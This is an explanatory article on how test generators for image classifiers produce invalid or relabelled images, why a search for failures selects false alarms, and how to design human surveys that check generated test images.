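# Checking that generated test images for vision models are valid and keep their labels

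## What makes a test image valid and its label correct

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually test it by holding back some labelled pictures during training and counting how many it gets right afterwards. Labelling these pictures costs money, and they cover only some of the kinds of images the classifier will receive in use. Software-testing researchers therefore write test generators, which are programs that create or alter images until a vision model (the model under test) returns a wrong answer. Researchers also call them test input generators, or TIGs. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, collected 89 papers on a single branch of this work, the earliest from 2017. They define an error as a gap between the model's output and the expected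 outcome. The expected outcome for a photograph labelled by a person is that label, but it is much less clear what determines the expected outcome for an image a program has just generated.

A test generator for a handwritten-digit classifier might start from a 9 that the classifier reads correctly, alter it little by little, and stop when the classifier returns 4. The starting image is the seed, 9 is the seed label, and the generator reports a failure because 4 is not 9. A person looking at the altered image might see one of three things. If it is still an obvious 9, the classifier is wrong. If the loop has opened at the top so that anyone would read a 4, the classifier is right and the seed label no longer fits. If the strokes have broken up into a scribble that nobody would call a digit, there is no right answer. A plain count of failures includes all three cases. *Benchmarking Generative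 AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows a misclassified digit of each kind side by side.

A failure is genuine only if the image is valid and the model's answer differs from the label people give. The model can still be wrong when generating the image has changed its label. If people now read the image as a 7 and the model returns 4, the model's answer is wrong, and so is the generator's record of the correct label. In a keynote abstract for the DeepTest workshop (2025), Shiva Nejati calls failures that come from invalid inputs spurious and considers them especially common in systems built on deep learning.

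### Why a network accepts any image

Ordinary software can reject invalid input. For example, a square-root function for positive numbers should raise an error when given −4, because a programmer specified that condition. A neural network, however, accepts any array of numbers with the right shape. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that returns the name of an animal when given a photograph of a car. This is unavoidable with the usual output layer, which converts the network's raw scores into confidences that add up to one across the listed labels. The network returns the label with the highest confidence, so it cannot return "none of these" unless that is one of the labels.

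Early experiments suggest that low confidence can't be relied on to flag invalid images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random noise and used an evolutionary algorithm to raise the confidence of a digit classifier that had an error rate of 0.94% on normal digits. In fewer than 50 generations, the algorithm found images for every digit from 0 to 9 that looked like static to people but that the classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. Even after they retrained the network with such images under an extra label, a new run of evolution produced images that fooled it. The exact percentages apply to networks of that time, but the same kind of output layer is still in use, including in the classifiers in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark.

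A test generator can also easily produce noise. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which allows 256^784 different images, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) points out that almost all of them look like noise. Nobody can define exactly which ones look like handwriting.

### The oracle problem

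In testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer to a test. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) explains why generated images lack one. Let O(x) be the correct label of an image x, and f(x) the label that the classifier returns. A test fails when f(x) ≠ O(x). But nobody has O as a program, and anyone who did would not need to train f. People can label the images instead, but paying them for each image defeats the purpose of generating images by the thousand.

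Generators get round this by borrowing a label. They take a seed s whose label is known, apply a change t with parameters p, and hold p within a limit d. The limit is supposed to guarantee that

$$d(p)\ \text{holds} \;\Rightarrow\; O(t(s,p)) = O(s).$$

If that implication is true, an answer other than O(s) on the changed image proves a failure. Only the implication is in doubt, because it contains O, which nobody has, and because in practice d is a threshold that somebody picked. Dunn and colleagues supported their choice with an earlier experiment in which people judged that about 80% of the generated tests kept the seed label. They considered this rate high enough to reveal faults. It probably is high enough to show whether a model has any, but too low to trust a single reported failure without checking it.

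Two early tools avoid the need for human labels by comparing model answers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) runs several models on the same image. If one self-driving model steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one model and compares its answers before and after a tiny change to the image. Both methods still need a meaningful image, because two models can disagree about a patch of static without either being at fault. The DLFuzz team looked at all 366 images the tool had produced and found none whose identity had changed, which is about what one would expect from changes too small to see.

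### Validity and three things that resemble it

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The input domain is the range of things the task is about. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) keeps this definition but refers to domain experts and the task's label set. Under both wordings, validity depends on the task as well as the image, so a photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier but valid for a vehicle classifier. An image can also be valid if its label differs from the seed label, as long as the new label is in the task's label set.

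Realism is a different property from validity. A photograph of a dog can be edited until it looks absurd and still be valid, as long as people recognise an animal in it. The car image is realistic but invalid. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated images from its generator, HyNeA, as up to 90% more realistic than those of existing methods. This result doesn't measure the share of images with a correct label.

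An image belongs to the training distribution if it statistically resembles the images the model learned from. A program can estimate this without human judges, so most automated validators (checks that accept or reject an image) rely on it. But an image inside the distribution can be invalid, and one outside it can be valid. For example, every MNIST digit sits on a pure black background. If faint grey noise is added to that background, people can read the digit as easily as before, although no training image looked like that. Similarly, one generator turned photographs from SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers, into black-and-white outlines. The outlines looked nothing like the training data, but people could still recognise house numbers in many of them.

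Validators can also accept images that people reject. Using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Riccio and Tonella obtained generated images made up of familiar textures and fragments that made no sense as a whole. Human assessors rejected some of them because they showed no real-world object. Two validators that measure distance from the training distribution accepted them all, because each fragment resembled the training data.

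Label preservation means that the seed image's label still describes the generated image. An image must be valid to preserve its label, but many valid images don't. In the same study, one generator started from a house number showing a 5 and produced a convincing house number that people read as a 1. A validity check should accept that image. If the classifier also returned 1, the generator reported a correct answer as a failure.

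### What the generators change

Generators change different things, and this largely determines how their images go wrong. The oldest tools change pixels. DeepXplore computes how to change each pixel so that the models' answers diverge and more of their neurons become active, then changes the image accordingly under a constraint, such as changing only the lighting or covering only a small patch. In its best-known example, a driving network steers left on a picture of a road but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. DLFuzz adds noise too faint to notice.

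Faint noise rarely spoils an image, but heavier changes can. For example, DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some seeds almost completely white or black. However, a search limited to faint noise stays close to its seeds and finds patterns that a working camera would rarely record. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider tools that work this way more useful for security testing than for checking ordinary function.

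Another family of generators searches the latent space of a generative model, which has learned to produce new images resembling its training data. The latent space is the compact set of numbers from which the model builds an image. Changing a few of these numbers can alter the slant of a digit or the pose of an animal, which faint pixel noise cannot do. These generators use three kinds of generative model.

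A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a sample of that distribution, which is a short list of latent numbers. Training penalises poor reconstructions and also pushes these distributions towards one standard distribution, so that neighbouring points in the latent space tend to decode into similar images. Sinvad, a tool by Kang and colleagues, adds a random value to one latent number at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. Kang and colleagues ran this procedure on raw pixels and on latent numbers, with the same target score. The pixel version produced static and the latent version produced something like a digit, though this comparison is based largely on looking at the images.

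A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A conditional GAN also receives a class label and learns to generate images of that class. Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues, uses a conditional GAN to generate a new seed image of a given class, then adjusts the activity in the network's early layers, which affect features such as shape and position more than edges and colours. Because the seed is itself generated, its label is the class that the tool requested. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) still uses a GAN, in this case a style-based one, and judges its images on validity, diversity and the faults they expose.

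A *diffusion model* learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to training pictures step by step until only noise remains. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often guided by a text prompt. In their 2024 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues were the first to include Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, in a test generator for image classifiers. HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains an auxiliary network from scratch for each test image, until the generated picture makes the model under test fail.

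All this training rewards images that resemble the training images and, if the model takes a class or prompt, match it. No person judges the results during training. A latent search therefore tends to stay near the training distribution, but it can still cross from one digit to another.

The remaining approach works on a drawn model of the object. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduces DeepJanus, which traces a handwritten digit as a set of smooth Bézier curves, shifts one of their control points, and converts the drawing back into a 28-by-28 image. The strokes stay smooth, like pen strokes, but the image may no longer show the same digit. In the paper, the upper part of one 5 closes into a circle, so a reader could take it for a 9, and another image resembles no digit. The method also needs a good way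 of drawing the object. One exists for digits, but when Riccio and Tonella compared generators in 2022, they found none for the photographs in ImageNet and left DeepJanus out of that part of the comparison.

### What the search minimises

Whatever they change, many generators steer by the same quantity. Let s now stand for the seed label and σ_i(x) for the model's confidence in label i on image x. The score is the confidence in the seed label minus the highest confidence in any other label:

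$$\text{score}(x) = \sigma_s(x) - \max_{i \neq s} \sigma_i(x)$$

Suppose the seed is an image of a 9, and the model gives 9 a confidence of 0.70 and the runner-up, 4, a confidence of 0.20. The score is the difference, 0.50. After the generator changes the image, the model may give 0.45 to 9 and 0.48 to 4, which lowers the score to −0.03. A negative score means that the model gives another label more confidence than the seed label, so the generator reports a failure.

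The search in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark keeps 25 latent vectors at a time. In each round it selects the ten with the lowest scores, combines and perturbs them to refill the population, and doubles the size of the perturbations if the best score has not changed. It stops at the first negative score or after 250 rounds. DeepJanus computes the same difference for pairs of similar images and looks for pairs with one positive and one negative score. According to *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), generators that alter the meaningful features of an input generally make random changes until they find a failure or run out of time.

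The seed label s stays fixed throughout, whatever the image now shows. Even when an image is valid and keeps its label, the model may fail on it because of a trace of the generator, such as the visible artefacts that Weissl and colleagues found in the output of earlier latent-space methods. Such a failure would not recur on a photograph.

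## Why a search for failures collects images with wrong labels

A test generator normally starts only from seeds that the model under test classifies correctly. The search in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark stops if the model misclassifies the seed image, and DeepJanus also uses only correctly classified seeds. The seed label, the model's answer and the label people would give are therefore the same at the start. When the model's answer later differs from the seed label, either the model has made a mistake or the object has changed, like the 9 that became a 4 when its loop opened. In the second case, the search records a correct answer as a failure.

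The score that guides the search contains only the model's confidences, so it cannot separate real failures from images whose labels have become wrong. The search may even favour the mislabelled images. If a classifier recognises digits much as people do, an effective way to lower its confidence in 9 is to make the image look less like a 9. Some generators deliberately look for images on the boundary between two classes. Mimicry, described in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), does this by mixing the features of both classes. Its images are usually valid if people can make out a class, but the mixing can also produce objects that nobody recognises.

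Most of the failures a generator reports can be images whose correct label has changed. In a 2022 comparison of five generators, Riccio and Tonella had people label the reported failures. Among the valid house-number images from SVHN, only 38% on average still showed the seed digit, and for two of the generators the share was 9%.

### How the share of false alarms depends on the model

A reported failure is a false alarm if the model gave the same answer that people would give. To estimate how common this is, suppose that every generated image is valid. Let c be the share of candidate images whose label the generator has changed, and e the share of candidates on which the model errs. Suppose also that the model errs equally often on changed and unchanged images, and that its wrong answer on a changed image never happens to be the seed label. The generator then reports all of the model's errors,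 e, plus every changed image that the model gets right, c(1 − e). The share of false alarms is

$$\frac{c(1-e)}{c(1-e)+e}$$

If 5% of 1,000 candidate images have changed label and the model errs on 2% of images, the model is right on 49 of the 50 changed images, which gives 49 false alarms. It errs on 20 of the 1,000 images, which gives 20 genuine failures. False alarms therefore make up 49 of the 69 reported failures, or about 71%. If the model errs on 10% of images instead, there are 45 false alarms and 100 genuine failures, and the share of false alarms falls to about 31%.

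The raw count of reported failures is also a poor measure of progress. The better model in this example makes a fifth as many errors as the worse one, but its count is almost half as high (69 instead of 145). A perfect model would have a count of 50, all of them false alarms. As a model improves, its count depends more on how often the generator produces images with wrong labels.

If the model's wrong answer on a changed image were always the seed label, the two shares would be almost unchanged, at 72% and 32%. Invalid images would add further spurious failures. The weakest assumption is that c and e are fixed rates. A search targets images that the model gets wrong, so e should be higher among its candidates than on ordinary test images. A good model also makes the search run longer and move further from the seed, which probably raises c. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the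 effect, but a tester can't use it to correct a failure count.

### A test with two digit classifiers

Testing this prediction requires comparing at least two models of different quality on the same task, with the same generator. Comparing models across tasks is not enough. In Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, for example, classifier accuracy ranges from 99.46% on MNIST to 75% on ImageNet, but handwritten digits and photographs also differ in how hard they are to generate.

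In their 2020 DeepJanus study, Riccio and Tonella trained the same network twice on the same 60,000 MNIST digits, changing only the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the network. One version reached 99.11% accuracy on test images and the other 84.34%. They ran DeepJanus against both and took 90 misclassified images from each, nine per digit. For each digit, they sorted the images by their distance from a standard computer-font version and drew one from each of nine equal groups, to cover the whole range of distances.

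Twenty people recruited online each named the digit in nine of these 180 images and rated their confidence from −2 to 2. Each also labelled one obvious digit as an attention check. For the better classifier, people failed to recognise the seed digit in 21 of 90 images, against 8 of 90 for the weaker one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). Even when people recognised the seed digit, they were less sure of the better classifier's images, with an average confidence of 0.46 against 1.52.

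In a separate survey, pairs of evaluators compared one image from each classifier and chose the one that was easier to read. Both chose the weaker classifier's image in 77 cases and the better classifier's image in 4, and they disagreed in 19.

The study counts an image as valid if the person who judged it named the seed digit. The survey offered only the ten digits, with no option for "not a digit", so the 21 images include scribbles as well as images that now look like a different digit. Average confidence on these 21 was −0.10, close to "borderline", which suggests many were hard to read rather than clear examples of another digit. Only one person judged each image, so some of the 29 misreadings may be human error.

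The result is in the predicted direction but smaller than the formula predicts. If the error rates on ordinary test images (0.89% and 15.66%) applied, the weaker classifier's 8 unrecognised images would imply that DeepJanus changed about 1.8% of labels, and the better classifier should have had about 60 unrecognised images out of 90 (own calculation). It had 21, probably because the search finds difficult images, on which even the better classifier errs far more often than 0.89% of the time. Most of the better classifier's reported failures still showed the seed digit.

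Riccio and Tonella repeated the comparison with two networks that steer a simulated car, where a failure means that the car leaves its lane. They replaced the human judges with a rule that counted a road as valid if its tightest curve had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in American highway guidelines for the car's speed. The better network was trained on 30 types of road and the weaker one on a single wavy road. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the better network failed was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the weaker one.

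They see this as a way to judge a classifier's quality. A classifier passes if it misclassifies a 5 only once the digit is unrecognisable or looks like a 6. But someone has to look at the images to check this, since the number of reported failures doesn't show it.

### Stronger models on photographs

Research on adversarial examples offers a similar test with photographs. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model fail. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data with their original labels, and researchers call the resulting models robust.

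In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to fool either an ordinary network or a robust version of it. They limited the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. People saw each altered image for 0.2 seconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog or bird. With a limit of 30, the changes that fooled the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but the changes that fooled one of the robust networks moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

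This strongly supports the selection effect, because the photographs and the limit were the same and only the model differed. Genuine failures are still possible, because people typically needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers shifted equally often. With changes between those two sizes, the network is wrong but people still recognise the original object.

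*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that images can lose their labels even under a limit on colour changes that many researchers use as a standard. The team attacked its most robust model on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The model misclassified 2,629 of the altered images, which three team members and GPT-4 then labelled. The team counted the original label as kept if at least two of the four gave it, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images, or 28% (own calculation), had lost their label.

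In 39% of these 727 images, the model and most of the raters gave the same new label, so the reported failures were false alarms in the strict sense. The rest showed no clear object. Removing all 727 raised the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study had only three raters, all from the research team. It measured the size of the problem for one strong model and had no weaker model for comparison, so it doesn't test whether the problem grows with model quality.

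A robust model's reported failures are not necessarily mostly false alarms. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the latent space of a GAN for images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty participants judged the resulting 1,008 images by choosing between the two models' labels. Each of the four models in the study matched participants' individual answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images generated using that model.

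That near-chance result follows partly from the design. The two models always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches each participant, and the average over the models must be 50%. The agreement among participants is more informative. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 85% to 87% of the time, so on most images people agreed fairly clearly that one of the two robust models was wrong. Another 17 robust models that weren't used to make the images agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Participants could not answer "neither", so the study doesn't show how many of the images were valid.

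### Why a small change can alter the label

Generators already limit how far they may change the seed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why this cannot guarantee the label. They study invariance-based adversarial examples, which are small changes that alter the correct label but leave the model's answer the same. In the notation used earlier, with f for the model's answer and O for the label people give, such an image x\* satisfies

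$$\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x)$$

where the model answers the original image x correctly, people can still assign x\* a label from the task, and ε is the limit on the change. An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, since the model's answer changes although the label is supposed to stay the same. In one case, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

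A limit on the distance from an image x would be safe for every x only if images with the same label as x were always closer to it than images with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could store one example of each class and correctly label any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

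Ordinary pixel distances don't reliably show whether an edit has changed an image's label. Replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird plainly visible. The size of the smallest label-changing edit also varies from image to image, so a single distance limit will be too loose for some seed images and too tight for others.

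To measure how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, their program found a training image of a different digit that looked similar after small rotations and shifts, then copied some of the differences into the original. One version limited how many pixels could change, and two others limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4 of the range from black to white. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

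| Type of change | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

These edits were meant to change the label, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary generator changes it. They do show that images within limits researchers had treated as safe can have other labels. The problem persists in more recent generators. Merabishvili and colleagues (2026) discarded images that failed two thresholds for similarity to the starting image. In their basic setting, human reviewers accepted only 11 of the 25 remaining MNIST images and 13 of the 25 remaining CIFAR-10 images.

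### Failures that the generator never reports

Invariance-based examples are real failures, but a generator that compares the model's answer with the seed label cannot find them. If the image has changed from a 3 to a 5 and the model still returns 3, the generator marks that answer as correct.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On 100 automatically generated images within that limit, it returned the original label 96 times but matched people's labels only 63 times. People had given 37 of these images a new label, so the classifier must have kept the old label on at least 33 of them (own calculation). A test generator would have recorded all 33 as passes. On the images edited by hand, the classifier matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The guarantee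 holds even for some images whose correct label has changed, so the guaranteed answer is wrong for those images.

Training a model to ignore larger changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter an image's label. On images where altering a few pixels had changed the label, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust models agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. A model could therefore have fewer reported failures because it ignores changes that matter.

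To find such failures, people have to label a sample of the images that the model appeared to pass. Many searches don't keep these images. The search in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark returns only the image that ends it. If the digit became a 5 several rounds earlier while the model still returned 3, the search misses that failure. It stops when the model returns 5, and reports this correct answer as a failure.

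## Asking people whether generated images are valid

Only people can settle whether a reported failure shows a valid image that still has its seed label, so a tester eventually has to run a survey. Riccio and Tonella's 2022 comparison includes a good one to copy, partly because its weak points are easy to see. They ran five generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus) until each had produced 100 images misclassified by a handwritten-digit classifier and 100 misclassified by a house-number classifier. For ImageNet, they took 20 images from each generator except DeepJanus. They split the total of 1,080 images over 110 online surveys of about ten images each (own calculation). Two people answered each survey, 220 in all.

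### Which images to show

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge only the images reported as failures. That is the right choice for a tester who wants to know how many reported failures are real. A random sample of everything the generator produced measures how often it spoils an image. This rate is usually lower than the rate among reported failures, because a search for failures tends to select spoiled images.

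The generator in *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) captions a photograph, uses a language model to change a detail in the caption (a yellow bird becomes a blue one), and redraws the picture with a diffusion model that follows the original edges. In a random sample of 300 redrawn ImageNet photographs, people found one that had lost its label. But among 100 that a classifier had got wrong, they judged only 82.7% valid.

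The selection effect can't explain all of this gap. The classifier got 53% of all the redrawn photographs wrong, so the random sample should have contained about 160 images it got wrong. If 17% of those were bad, people should have found about 28 bad images, but they found one (own calculation). Baresi and colleagues mention using two types of question, so a difference in wording may explain some of the gap.

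A survey also needs enough images, because asking more people about each image doesn't make up for having too few. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, the Mimicry study, about 20 people judged each image, but they saw only ten images per generator and dataset. Even with about 200 answers per combination, a single odd image can move the result by ten percentage points. With 100 images, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and with 20 images by about 22 (own calculation).

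To save computing time, Riccio and Tonella started every search from one class per dataset (the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet). This makes the task equally hard for all the generators, so the comparison is fairer, but the results cover only those classes. When Maryam and colleagues later used two ImageNet classes, 93% of the valid pizza images that their diffusion model generated with small search steps kept their label, but only 49% of the valid teddy bear images did.

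If all the images in a survey come from the same seed class, respondents can also guess the expected label. After several 5s in a row, someone may well read an ambiguous digit as a 5. Mixing seed classes within a survey avoids this.

The survey should also include some unaltered seeds, because people don't always agree with the official label of an ordinary photograph. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. If a generator starts from one of these photographs, the seed label is already wrong, and without unaltered seeds in the survey, the tester would blame the generator for the error.

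### Asking for a class or asking for confirmation

Riccio and Tonella asked people which class each image showed, without telling them the seed label. Merabishvili and colleagues instead gave two assessors the source class and asked whether the image was a valid example of it. The yes/no question is quicker to answer and works equally well with ten classes or a thousand. But a "no" can mean that the image shows a different digit or that it shows no digit, so researchers can't use the answers to tell changed labels from invalid images.

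The yes/no question also makes people more likely to say yes. The best evidence comes from research on ImageNet's labels. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name, then showed crowd workers a grid of the results and asked them to tick every picture that contained the class. The workers never saw the other classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, repeated this task on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, but asked about roughly 14 possible labels for each photograph instead of one. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. They often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when a picture seemed to contain a single object.

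Tsipras and colleagues then showed new workers the most popular labels side by side and asked them to pick one for each object. These workers chose far fewer labels, evidently because they could see the alternatives. If a generated image shows a 5 that has half turned into a 6, a worker might answer "yes" to both "Is this a 5?" and "Is this a 6?" A tester who asked only the first question would count the label as kept.

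Test generators probably show the same bias, although none of these studies tested this directly. The Mimicry study let people choose among all the classes, while Merabishvili and colleagues, who built on Mimicry, asked for confirmation. The table compares the share of answers that named the original class in the first study with the share of images that assessors confirmed in the second study's basic setting.

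| Dataset | People chose the original class | People confirmed the class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 52% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42% | 92% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and accessories. Some of its classes, such as shirts, pullovers and coats, look much alike at that size, so a leading question should distort answers most on this dataset. It is also the only dataset with a large gap. This is at best weak evidence that leading questions explain the gap, because the studies used different classifiers and Merabishvili and colleagues filtered their images first.

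If a study asks people only for an image's class, someone who is sure it shows a 5 may give the same answer as someone torn between 5 and 6, although the definition of validity requires a confident label. A confidence rating, which Riccio and Tonella used in their 2020 DeepJanus study, would distinguish these two people. The Mimicry study let people tick every class they recognised, so they could report seeing both digits.

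People may also reject an image because it is ugly. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) describes a survey in which people answered one yes/no question about whether each generated picture matched its text prompt and another about its quality. The second question let people report poor quality separately, so that it would affect their first answer less. A validity survey could likewise include a separate question about realism.

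### Which answers to offer

For images of digits, Riccio and Tonella let people choose either one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit" ("not a house number" for house numbers). The "not a" option is essential, but their 2020 survey lacked it.

People can't reasonably search a list of 1,000 ImageNet classes for every image, so Riccio and Tonella offered four answers: pizza, the class the classifier had returned, another real-world object, or no real-world object. This makes the survey easy to answer, but it brings back part of the problem with yes/no questions, because pizza is on the list for every image and people have only one other named class to compare it with.

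The third answer is also too broad. It covers both a zebra and a giraffe because both are real-world objects. Only the zebra has its own ImageNet class, so only the zebra is valid under the strict definition. Even for the zebra, the survey doesn't record which animal people saw, so the tester can't check whether the classifier's answer was right unless that answer was the class on the list.

Maryam and colleagues lengthened the list to eleven answers: the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier returned most often for that task, and the same two general options. This covers more of the likely labels, but it relies on the classifier's errors to suggest the correct answer, so people still can't name what an image shows if the classifier rarely returns that class.

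Tsipras and colleagues made a separate list of labels for each image. They combined the official label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, asked workers about each label separately, and kept only the labels that many workers accepted, typically fewer than five. Other workers then chose from this list. The method needs two rounds of paid work, but the final list reflects what people saw in the image as well as what models predicted.

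Another option is to merge classes. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) combined 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and fruit, and let people answer by clicking an icon. This works well if the tester cares only about gross errors, but it hides any change from one breed of dog to another. A tester would also have to add an option for images that show none of the 16.

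The instructions also have to define what counts as an example of a class. Volkov and colleagues repeatedly faced questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and they kept revising their rules after labelling had started. They first asked annotators to label every object they could find, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to objects that stand out at first sight. Image generators will often raise questions about what counts, because they readily turn photographs into something like drawings. House numbers also need a rule, because photographs in SVHN often include part of a neighbouring digit. The question should be about the digit in the middle.

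### Whom to ask

Riccio and Tonella define validity by what domain experts can recognise, but they recruited ordinary workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This is reasonable for digits and pizza, since almost everyone is an expert on them, but it fails for classes that most people can't tell apart, such as the 24 breeds of terrier in ImageNet. When Tsipras and colleagues' workers chose the main object from a short list that included the official label, they picked that label for only about 80% of the photographs. Some of the remaining 20% had wrong labels or several objects, but a tester who used such workers on generated terriers would still see many apparent label changes that the generator didn't cause.

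Adding more workers won't necessarily fix this, because workers tend to make the same mistakes. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels on closely related categories. For their own project, they trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and stayed in contact with them throughout, so they could change the rules when an awkward case turned up. That is hard to do with a crowd that has already read its instructions.

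Even trained annotators made many mistakes. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study in which annotators re-examined difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

Riccio and Tonella's survey ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its page *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, so nobody can now repeat the survey on the same platform. The *Progressive Seed Pruning* survey used Prolific, a competitor, and accepted only people who had evaluated AI output before. These people need less explanation, but they may also be unusually quick to spot a generator's flaws, which is unhelpful if the survey is meant to test whether an ordinary person would recognise the object.

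Testing people in a laboratory gives researchers more control than any online survey. Li and colleagues recruited 19 students, tested their eyesight and colour vision, and sat them in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had two seconds to click an answer. They earned a bonus for good scores. The study collected 11,400 answers, or 600 per person (own calculation).

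The same experiment shows a limit of human judgement. The images were heavily distorted photographs, and the best models matched or beat the best participants. A model could still name the objects in some images that nobody could recognise, although the usual definition counts such images as invalid. Whether an image like this counts as valid depends partly on how long people are allowed to look at it and how large it is on their screen.

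### Screening out careless answers

Riccio and Tonella accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. They also included one image with an obvious answer in each survey as an attention check, and used only the surveys of people who got it right. In the Mimicry study, an attention question reduced the number of participants from 30 per dataset to about 20.

A single attention check is still weak. Someone who clicks at random passes one time in eleven if the check has eleven options, and one time in four if it has four. With three checks of four options each, the chance of passing all three falls to one in 64 (own calculation). Correctly answering a question about an obvious image also shows only that a person was paying attention to that question, not that they looked carefully at the difficult images, which decide the result.

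*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes stricter screening in a much larger project, in which 1,436 crowd workers gave 438,667 answers about generated images. Workers first received training and took an examination. The organisers then planted test tasks among the real ones, limited how much each person could do in a day, and blocked people based on their response times. In the *Progressive Seed Pruning* survey, the answer buttons stayed hidden for a short time after each image loaded, so that nobody could click through without waiting.

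Testers should plant only clear images as checks on assessors. If a tester plants borderline digits and decides in advance what they show, the tester will exclude everyone who reads them differently, and the remaining assessors will agree with the tester more than the public would.

Attention checks don't prove that a person gave the answer. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* mentions a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the marketplace's workers used AI to do their jobs. The share may be different for image questions, but current AI models can easily name an obvious digit, so they would pass an attention check that asks for one. If workers give the images to a model, the survey compares one model with another. The safest defence is to run the survey in a laboratory or with a small team that the tester knows.

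### What to compute

People's answers give two percentages: the share of images they called valid, and the share of valid images to which they gave the seed label. Riccio and Tonella report both. A useful third percentage is how often the model under test gave the same answer as people, because the first two don't show whether the model was right about an image whose label has changed.

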